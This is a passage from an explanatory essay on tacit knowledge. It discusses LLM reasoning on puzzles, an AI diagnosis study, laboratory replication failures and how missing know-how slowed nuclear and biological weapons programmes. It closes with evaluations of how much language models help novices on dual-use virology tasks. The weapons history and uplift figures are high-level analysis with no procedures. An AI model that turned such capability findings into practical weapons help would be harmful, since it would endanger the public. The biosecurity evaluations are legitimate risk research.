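An opposite kind of failure occurs when so much text repeats one answer that a model gives it even when it no longer fits. When asked about a dead cat shut in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%. It had answered the familiar puzzle about Schrödinger's cat, which is alive at the start.

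### Whether the models or their texts improve

Collins and Thorne use this picture to argue that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down solutions, which the models absorb. Their evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, though the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that the models had either picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or received the answer from their developers.

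To test this, Collins and Thorne needed a version that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether a contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. Of the 14 people who replied, they counted the answers of ten, and all ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat, for milk or meat.

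People did much better than the models, though the comparison was not quite even. Collins and Thorne set aside four of the people's replies, two of which were a bare yes or no, but counted every model that gave the standard answer. Even if all four count against the people, 10 out of 14 noticed the point and none of the models did. The models failed to see which fact mattered, as Dreyfus predicted. Their arithmetic was correct for anyone who wanted the car, however, so the test measured attention to the situation more than the ability to reason. Collins and Thorne also expected models to pass within a year or two of publication, because people would by then have written about the puzzle. We could therefore learn little from a later success on the same question, since the model might have read about the puzzle or might be a better model.

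Open problems in mathematics make a better test, because there is no published solution for a model to learn from. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous ones, with proofs that a computer can check line by line. New human writing cannot explain these results. The systems drew on published methods, as any mathematician does, but they still had to find the proofs themselves.

Collins and Thorne partly answer this by making an exception for "hypernormal" fields, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They think machines could contribute there, as they do in games with fixed rules. Mathematics fits this description in one respect, because the rules for checking a proof are exact, but finding a proof that has escaped people for decades is hardly routine. If every field in which a machine succeeds is then classed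 as hypernormal, the theory can never be proved wrong. Their own example of a hypernormal field is molecular biology, yet many people expect tacit laboratory skill to hold AI back there.

They also make a stronger and a weaker version of their claim. In one passage, they say the apparent improvement in reasoning is an illusion produced by new human writing. In their conclusion, they say new writing explains only one class of improvements, and changes to the models may explain others. The weaker claim is plausible for puzzles that circulated online. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict the stronger one. They also contradict the view in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models cannot make scientific breakthroughs because training favours whatever people have written most often. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a success, including steps that were rare in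 the training text.

A theorem follows from its axioms, so a good enough reasoner can derive it from the written axioms without any further information. The right position of the laboratory dial does not follow from anything written down. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that models reason, but weak evidence that they can learn facts like the dial's position without observation.

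### Simulated diagnosis

To diagnose a patient, a doctor has to reason from general knowledge and also find out about that particular patient. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has to ask for information it doesn't have. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose the next question or test.

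*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with two or three sentences about each patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case and revealed a finding only if the system asked for it. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, which gave it a fact about the patient that no amount of medical reading could have supplied. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

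MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases in the 2026 study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Memory of the published answers probably does not explain the lead, since the 2025 version did about as well on 56 recent cases, most of which appeared after the models it used had been trained.

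References helped the physicians, but most of the gap remained. Nori and colleagues suggest that a frontier model has both a generalist's range and a specialist's depth, which no single doctor has. That fits the idea that breadth from text is itself a large advantage. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the physicians in the 2025 version were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and neither version included specialist teams.

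For tacit knowledge, the more important limitation is that each case record already contains what some clinician saw and felt. Before anyone could write that a patient's spleen was enlarged, a doctor had to press on the abdomen and recognise the enlargement by touch. MAI-DxO could submit a question about the spleen and receive the answer in clinical language. As in the MYCIN trial half a century earlier, the machine worked from findings that people with trained senses had already made. The physicians also worked by text chat, so they could not use anything they might have noticed by looking at the patient.

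Real records also have gaps. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, their page on the benchmark, that if the system ordered a test the original doctors had never done, the gatekeeper invented a realistic result. In the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis, so the invented results probably didn't provide hints. A hospital has no gatekeeper to fill gaps in the record, so someone has to go back to the patient.

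Patients are a less dependable source than a gatekeeper. *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a report on the Russian news site Hi-News.ru, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which ordinary people who used chatbots to make sense of symptoms did no better than people without AI. The report blames the way people talk to the chatbots, not a lack of medical knowledge in the models. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. That would test whether the system can draw out what a patient has not thought to mention, though someone else will still have to do the physical examination.

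### Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

The dispute between Ryle and his critics Stanley and Williamson, who count know-how as factual knowledge, seems to bear directly on this question. Part of the critics' case is linguistic. Someone who knows where the station is knows of some place that the station is there. Stanley and Williamson argued that, in the same way, someone who knows how to do something knows of some way that it is a way to do it.

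They also answered Ryle's argument that applying a fact would require knowing another fact, and so on without end. The regress starts only if a person must consider a fact before acting on it, and people often don't. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the handle opens the door without stopping to think about it.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it does not follow that text could contain every skill, because a written description may not specify the right way of moving precisely enough. The information limit applies to unrecorded facts as well as to skills. If Ryle was right to judge know-how by performance, a model trained on text can still have skills. A model that writes grammatical English already has one, which it learned from examples much as a child does.

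The choice between the two views matters more when a model can advise but not act. Stanley and Williamson held that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she cannot perform herself. A language model that explains how to handle a pipette is in a similar position. On their view it might know how to handle one, whereas Ryle would want to see it done. Either way, the instructor's knowledge helps a pupil only if the pupil can turn her words into the right movements.

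## Why can scientists not always repeat an experiment from the published paper?

Scientists write the methods section of a paper so that others can repeat the work. They list the materials, settings and steps for readers who already have similar training, so a methods section should come closer to replacing the expert than almost any other text. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins studied how well this worked by following physicists who were trying to copy a new laser.

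### The TEA laser

The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. Earlier designs failed at that pressure because the electricity jumped through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser used pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had it working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

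In 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed.

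Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other gaps were unintentional, like the one Collins described in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser took its pulse from a big, heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge), connected by a lead to the upper electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, so people who worked from the diagram stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed a very sudden pulse. Visitors to a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too.

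*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's work, doubts that this counts as knowledge, since early builders copied the short lead without knowing that its length mattered. "Knowledge" may be the wrong word, but questioning the people who had the laser would still not have helped someone trying to build one.

Written detail could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group tried to follow the equations and found it impossible. Two other groups built working lasers with rougher methods. One filed the electrodes to shape using templates, and the other, an American group, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

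Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the TEA laser without help, and noted that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so other scientists could buy one instead of building it.

### The sapphire measurements

With sapphire, the delay in repeating the experiment lasted about 20 years. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibrations take about 0.22 × Q/f seconds to fall to half their size. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because it would add less noise to the signal.

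Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported quality factors for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 5 × 10⁷. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the Moscow figure meant that a vibration took about 37 minutes to halve in amplitude, compared with less than five minutes elsewhere. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results but could not rule out that Moscow had special crystals developed for military use.

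Collins recounts that in the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow group then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. The Russian physicist left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but got a Q of only about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists had watched him work and went on trusting him, although his reply would normally have sounded like an excuse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after a week of long days, they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such value in the West.

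They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the Russian crystals did not explain it. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. But personal contact may not have been the only way to get the result. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian results, using tungsten wire to hold the crystal.

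### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

The sapphire case illustrates Collins's list of five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass to each other on laboratory visits. The list is older than his division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and is more useful for deciding what a better paper, a video or a good interviewer could supply.

Concealed knowledge is what scientists choose not to tell others, or what a journal has no room to print. For example, physicists with TEA lasers often answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Longer papers can include the details that authors would otherwise cut for space, and visitors can learn more by asking questions if the scientists are willing to answer.

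Mismatched salience occurs when the host does not realise that something needs explaining and the visitor does not know to ask. For example, the Glasgow group hung its crystals on long threads, like those planned for full-size detectors. The Russian scientist used very short threads, which were less likely to draw energy out of the crystal. The Moscow group had published a drawing of a short suspension, but readers could easily take it for a rough diagram. One more sentence would have made the length clear, if anyone had known that readers needed it. A video or a persistent questioner might also have revealed it.

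People convey ostensive knowledge by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, because words and photographs fail to convey it. The thread that held the sapphire needed grease. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist could tell by looking that the band of grease on the crystal was slightly too thin. Video can help here, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) mentions a journal that has scientists film their techniques. Video probably helps less with showing how tightly a clamp should grip.

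The Glasgow scientists lacked a whole set of habits, including how much grease to use, which thread to choose and how carefully to adjust the clamp. The same editorial suggests that the missing secret was the source of the grease, because the Russian sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear. In Collins's account, though, he used lard just as readily, and the Moscow group's book had already mentioned pork fat.

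A visitor picks up unrecognised knowledge by copying a host's habit that neither of them knows is important, as happened with the laser's short lead. In a working-paper version of the study, Collins gives the example of the varnish used by the violin maker Stradivarius, whose apprentices learned to use it centuries before anyone realised that its properties mattered. Asking questions cannot reveal such a habit. A film might happen to record it, but someone would still have to copy everything in the film or find out by experiment which details matter.

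Uncognised knowledge covers abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people acquire without knowing how they do it. Collins thought the Moscow and Glasgow groups passed none of it between them, because both were already trained physicists. He believed people could acquire it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, though language models have since learned grammar from text.

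The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value when several runs in a morning agreed, whereas their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins therefore proposed that papers should state how many attempts the first success took and how many a practised team still needs. In his invented example, the first success takes about 165 runs and later ones take about seven. This information would take up a few lines in a journal, and a reader who had failed 20 times would know it was too early to give up.

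### How craft becomes routine

A difficult technique rarely stays difficult. Collins describes four routes by which it becomes routine:

1. Scientists meet and work together until things that were not obvious become obvious.
2. Research shows why a habit works, and then someone can write it down.
3. Know-how that nobody can explain spreads from person to person until most of the field has it.
4. Someone packages the technique as a machine or kit, and its users no longer need the know-how.

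Small faults can greatly reduce the yield of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA, because their effects compound over repeated cycles. Lynch describes the procedure in *A Sociology of Knowledge Machine*. Laboratory staff heat a sample to separate the two strands of its DNA, then cool it so that short pieces of DNA called primers attach at the ends of the chosen stretch. They warm it again, and an enzyme builds a matching strand on each single strand. Each cycle ideally doubles the DNA, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion. If the amount grows by a factor of only 1.8 per cycle, the final yield is less than a twentieth of that.

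Kary Mullis had the idea for PCR in 1983 while working for the biotechnology company Cetus. At first, scientists had to move the tubes by hand and keep adding fresh enzyme because the heat destroyed it, according to The Scientist's *The history and evolution of PCR*. Sharrer's *Mr. Cycle* describes a prototype machine that Cetus had by 1985. The company switched to a heat-resistant enzyme in 1986, and Buguliskis dates PerkinElmer's commercial machine to 1987. The machine automated the heating and cooling without anyone having to put a technician's skill into words.

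Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, found that PCR had standard uses in many settings but was still "often problematic". Even so, an estimate of how much skill a technique demands can be out of date within a few years, as can any forecast of what AI could help a novice do at the bench. The total amount of tacit knowledge in science need not shrink as older techniques become routine, because scientists keep developing new experiments that are difficult at first.

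### How much published methods leave out

Collins admitted that the laser was probably an unusually good illustration of his argument. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides a more systematic measure. In 2013, it set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone.

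For 17 experiments the team needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and how densely the cells were growing. It needed "some" or "moderate" clarification for 137, and "strong" or "extreme" clarification for 39. One paper in the last group did not give the number of cells injected into each mouse. A competent laboratory can fill some gaps with its usual practice, as the team sometimes did, so the count of zero makes the problem look worse than it is. But a laboratory cannot learn from its usual practice how many cells the original researchers injected, and reading more papers will not help if nobody published the number.

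Scientists could have stated most of these missing details in a line, so the omissions reflect how they write papers more than the limits of language. When asked for help, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments, and barely helpful, unhelpful or silent for 78. One reply to a request for details was that the laboratory had used "a standard procedure".

Full instructions did not remove every difficulty. The team published peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments and started 76 of them. It had to change the protocol for 51, and could make all the necessary changes for only 21. In one experiment, the tumour cells did not glow inside the mice as they should have, so the team selected brighter cells and adjusted the timing. In another, it needed at least 80% of the cells to show an inserted gene and never reached that level, even with suggestions from the original authors.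 The team eventually completed 50 experiments. Cost and delay stopped many of the others, so not all of them failed for lack of know-how.

### Missing know-how or a wrong result?

An experiment may also fail to repeat because the original result was wrong. The team compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments with the originals. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, where the original study had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) take the results to suggest that cancer research produces many findings that others cannot reproduce. The biologist Mina Bissell, however, had warned in 2013 that the drive to replicate could unfairly discredit work that depends on techniques people learn better in person.

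To tell the two explanations apart, scientists need a sign, separate from the disputed result, that the experiment is working. A TEA laser gave a clear sign because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Physicists had no such sign for Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors of the 1960s. They could not tell whether a detector worked unless they knew whether there were waves for it to detect, and that was what they were arguing about. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress.

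Biologists can often tell whether a failed replication counts against the original claim by checking the steps along the way. If the tumours in a drug study never grow, the experiment hasn't tested the claim about the drug. That claim becomes doubtful if the tumours grow and the drug reaches them but has no effect. Errington and colleagues therefore treat the original claim as untested when they could not carry out the experiment as described, though the failure may still raise suspicions.

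How much a successful result proves also depends on which way mistakes tend to push it. Clumsy work drains energy from a sapphire crystal and lowers its Q, which is hard to raise by accident. A few high readings from Moscow were therefore better evidence than many low ones from elsewhere. Where contamination can produce the effect, success in one laboratory is weaker evidence, and a visitor may learn the mistake along with the technique.

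Scientists can guard against excuses for a failed repeat by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a fair one. Reviewers of one cancer protocol raised no objection to substitute cell lines, but blamed the substitutes once the result came out differently. The reviewers may have been right, but showing that would take another experiment. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) found that psychologists faced similar questions about what counts as the same experiment and the same result.

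The most direct way to test whether other laboratories failed for lack of know-how is to have the original experimenters repeat the work in front of others. In 2014, a team in Japan announced STAP cells as an easy route to stem cells. A reader commenting on Nature's editorial pointed out that defenders of the cells had argued that other laboratories lacked the know-how. Haruko Obokata, who had led the research, then tried for months under supervision and could not make the cells either.

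## How much did missing know-how slow weapons programmes?

A physicist who cannot repeat a published measurement can give up or wait for a colleague to visit. Governments that want nuclear weapons have stronger reasons to keep trying, and some began with plans that had already worked elsewhere. Their history can help show whether missing know-how stops people or only delays them, but its effect is hard to separate from other problems because these governments were often also short of money, material and political support.

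### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors for perhaps two generations, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, contrary to the common view that this is impossible. The textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the craft.

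Part of their evidence is that the physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project badly underestimated the work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought making a bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was ready. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial. However, some of what the physicists lacked was not tacit knowledge but facts that nobody had yet discovered, such as how plutonium behaves.

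MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The interviewees thought a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured result. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the program. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. When the United States paused testing for three years from 1958, some staff began to trust their calculations too much. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons.

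Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress how much they learned from testing. But colleagues who supported a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. A bigger limitation is that most interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons, which leave much less room for error than a crude first bomb.

### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish the warheads of its Trident missiles. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and at least a year to its schedule. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) attribute the loss of skill to retirements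 and changed priorities after the Cold War in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons.

Los Alamos later explained that the first new batches had failed because modern purification removed an impurity from the raw material that the product needed. The original workers had never known the impurity mattered, and the laboratory had to find this out by experiment. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge. The laboratory had money, expert chemists and samples of the old product, so a country starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

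### Working from someone else's plans

*The Less Apparent Component*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reviews what happened when other programmes received such plans. Dennis wrote it as a private citizen without access to classified material.

The Soviet Union had the best documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He recalled that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. This repeated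 work may overstate how much know-how they lacked, since a careful team would have checked stolen plans anyway. The documents did save effort by helping the team concentrate on one approach, where the Americans had pursued several.

The following dates come mainly from MacKenzie and are approximate for the later programmes.

| Programme | Began | First explosion | Years | What it could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
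| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen American plans |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on nuclear material in the war, but not on weapons |
| China | c. 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, with little help on design |
| India | c. 1964 | 1974 | 10 | A civilian nuclear programme |

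Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, which suggests that personal experience was not the main constraint. Britain's veterans, including Fuchs, wrote a working manual from memory, while the Soviet Union had only the papers. Some know-how was missing because the veterans had not worked on every part of the bomb, but other government departments were also reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on nuclear material. MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the know-how were as local as the strongest version of the thesis implies.

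These totals cannot show how much missing know-how delayed each programme, because each country had to produce nuclear material while it was learning to build a weapon. If the material takes four years and the learning takes three, the programme takes four years, and it would take just as long if its designers had known everything at the start. Missing know-how delays the first bomb only if the designers finish after the material is ready.

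Cases where material was not the obstacle are therefore more revealing. One is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. It could use the national stock of material, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and one left the test tower standing. Livermore's first success came in March 1955. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, since few of the staff had designed a weapon before. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out new ideas, and experienced designers might have failed with them too.

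The other case is Pakistan. According to press reports that Dennis cites cautiously, China gave it the blueprints of a bomb and enough material for two in 1982. Dennis judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's work, and American officials said that Pakistan needed several years to get a proven design to work. One said that having a cookbook does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try". This case best fits the claim that documents are not enough, but it also has the weakest sources, since it rests on anonymous officials describing a secret programme.

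Iraq bought a lot of equipment abroad and collected the open literature, but by 1991 it had neither a finished weapon design nor enough fissile material. MacKenzie quotes a judgement that its "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled people. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards a more difficult way of making the material, and Iraq then lost the Gulf War in 1991. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the programme's failure.

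Missing a small piece of know-how may delay a weapons programme only briefly. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers kept losing machines because their technicians had not taken a simple precaution during assembly. The engineers had plenty of written information, but it lacked that detail. They worked it out by trial and error, and probably lost a few weeks. Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They usually sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories, often as part of a civilian energy programme, so a good deal of tacit knowledge spread quite openly.

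### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 American officials wanted to know which countries might be next to get the bomb, so Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that they started in the university library and worked part-time for three years. They described each test they wanted to run in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who sent back the calculated result. They submitted their design in 1967, and a weapons designer eventually told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

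Nautilus concludes that access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. The experiment supports that view on bomb design. Three capable people without an apprenticeship worked out a bomb design in much less than the ten years that weapons designers said it took to train a designer. The experiment's result and the ten-year estimate are compatible if the long training is mainly for advanced weapons.

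A design on paper leaves out most of the work done by the 3,000 people at Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was already clear in April 1943, when new recruits heard it explained in five lectures, and the laboratory spent the next two years working out how to build one. The three physicists did not have to produce nuclear material, make parts to the necessary standard or find out why a part had failed. They were also given calculated test results, which were not in the library and which a real country would have had to get from its own experiments, with equipment it might not have and staff who might not know how to use it. Nobody built the bomb, so the verdict on their design was itself an expert's judgement.

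MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted part of this. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they wrote that their research did not rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they were prepared to take short cuts. They added that South Africa had done this to some extent. Their thesis is therefore stronger for a modern arsenal than for a single primitive bomb.

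### Biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons programmes mostly use equipment and organisms with ordinary civilian uses, while nuclear programmes need rare material that governments can guard. Even so, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, thinks very few countries have succeeded in making biological weapons. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with programme veterans, compares the American and Soviet programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. By her definition, which requires a tested weapon able to cause mass casualties, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded.

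The American and Soviet bioweapons programmes both took years to build the necessary know-how. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that American veterans estimated it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough, although they had recruited from leading universities. A new Soviet institute staffed by eminent virologists needed about five years, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them.

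In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that designed a weapon and sent full protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions. Even then, the result differed from the original. She argues from this case that AI-written instructions would leave the same gaps, a claim that trials with novices test more directly.

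In her account, some of the knowledge belongs to individuals, some to teams and some to the way an organisation works. A team's knowledge tends to disappear when its members separate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for countries such as Iran. She argues that at institutes where the important knowledge belonged to teams, the payments helped to preserve weapons knowledge that might otherwise have disappeared.

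Good scientists could achieve little if the organisation around them was bad or kept changing. The American programme was repeatedly reorganised, and its projects stopped and started because it had low priority. The Soviet programme had enormous resources, but political interference and secrecy cut its scientists off from each other, and some of them faked results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to bioweapons* found that hiding a programme makes these problems worse, because people who must not be noticed cannot share knowledge freely. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how by moving its work to a safer site.

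Reviewers of the book broadly accepted this, but raised problems for anyone who takes comfort from it. Jacques Hymans, a contributor to the roundtable, pointed to an accidental leak from a Soviet facility in 1979, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leaked material was not yet a weapon. She is right by her definition, but a programme can evidently fail to meet military requirements and still be capable of a massacre. Hymans also noted that South Africa's programme achieved its main aim of supplying the means for assassinations.

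Hymans and another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was so badly run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some directors shielded their institutes from the worst of the system. Her answer is plausible, but five cases are too few to test it. The three programmes she counts as failures were all small, secret and poorly managed, so the comparison can't show how they would have done with the same knowledge and better organisation.

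### Slower, or stopped?

Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. The nuclear record fits this fairly well. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal help from anyone who had designed one, and Pakistan and North Korea later built theirs despite strong foreign opposition.

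His conclusion is about states that have the resources and time and make the bomb a priority. This risks circularity, since it is easy to call a state determined because it succeeded. Libya reportedly arranged to buy a complete system for producing weapons, though Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it, and then gave up its programme in 2003. Had it persisted, it might or might not have learned the skills. The failures are also a biased sample, since many of the regimes that tried in secret chose staff for their loyalty and punished bad news, and would probably have struggled even with better instructors.

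A delay can also become a failure if something else ends the programme first. Iraq's programme ran from the mid-1970s until war and inspections ended it in 1991, and a faster one might have succeeded. Dennis values the delay mainly because it gives other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions. For a small group that the police may find before it finishes, a few extra years of learning could be enough to prevent it from building a weapon.

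This history supports the first step of the limiting argument better than the third. The programmes did need know-how that their documents lacked, and lacking it set some of them back badly. But most of the successful ones recreated it with their own staff and laboratories, through repeated failures, rather than getting it from people who already had it. Reading alone does not provide that kind of learning.

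## Do language models make up for a lack of laboratory skill?

Weapons programmes filled the gaps in their documents by trial and error. A language model might shorten that process, because a beginner can describe what went wrong and ask what to change. But even a model trained on every manual has no hands-on experience, and its advice may not be enough for someone who has none either. Testing this in a real laboratory takes weeks, so most researchers began with written tests, which are much cheaper.

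### Ahead of the experts on paper

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Published methods sections seldom explain what to do when an experiment fails, so the result suggests that a good deal of practical laboratory knowledge is at least partly recorded in text.

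A beginner may not be able to use what a model knows. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave difficult biology questions and computer tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

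Beginners' odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with the models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. Experts had taken four of the tests using the internet, and beginners with models beat them on three. On virology troubleshooting, beginners scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

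The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while beginners who used them scored 25%. Some of the models' knowledge evidently did not reach the beginners' answers, because the beginners asked the wrong questions or did not accept good advice.

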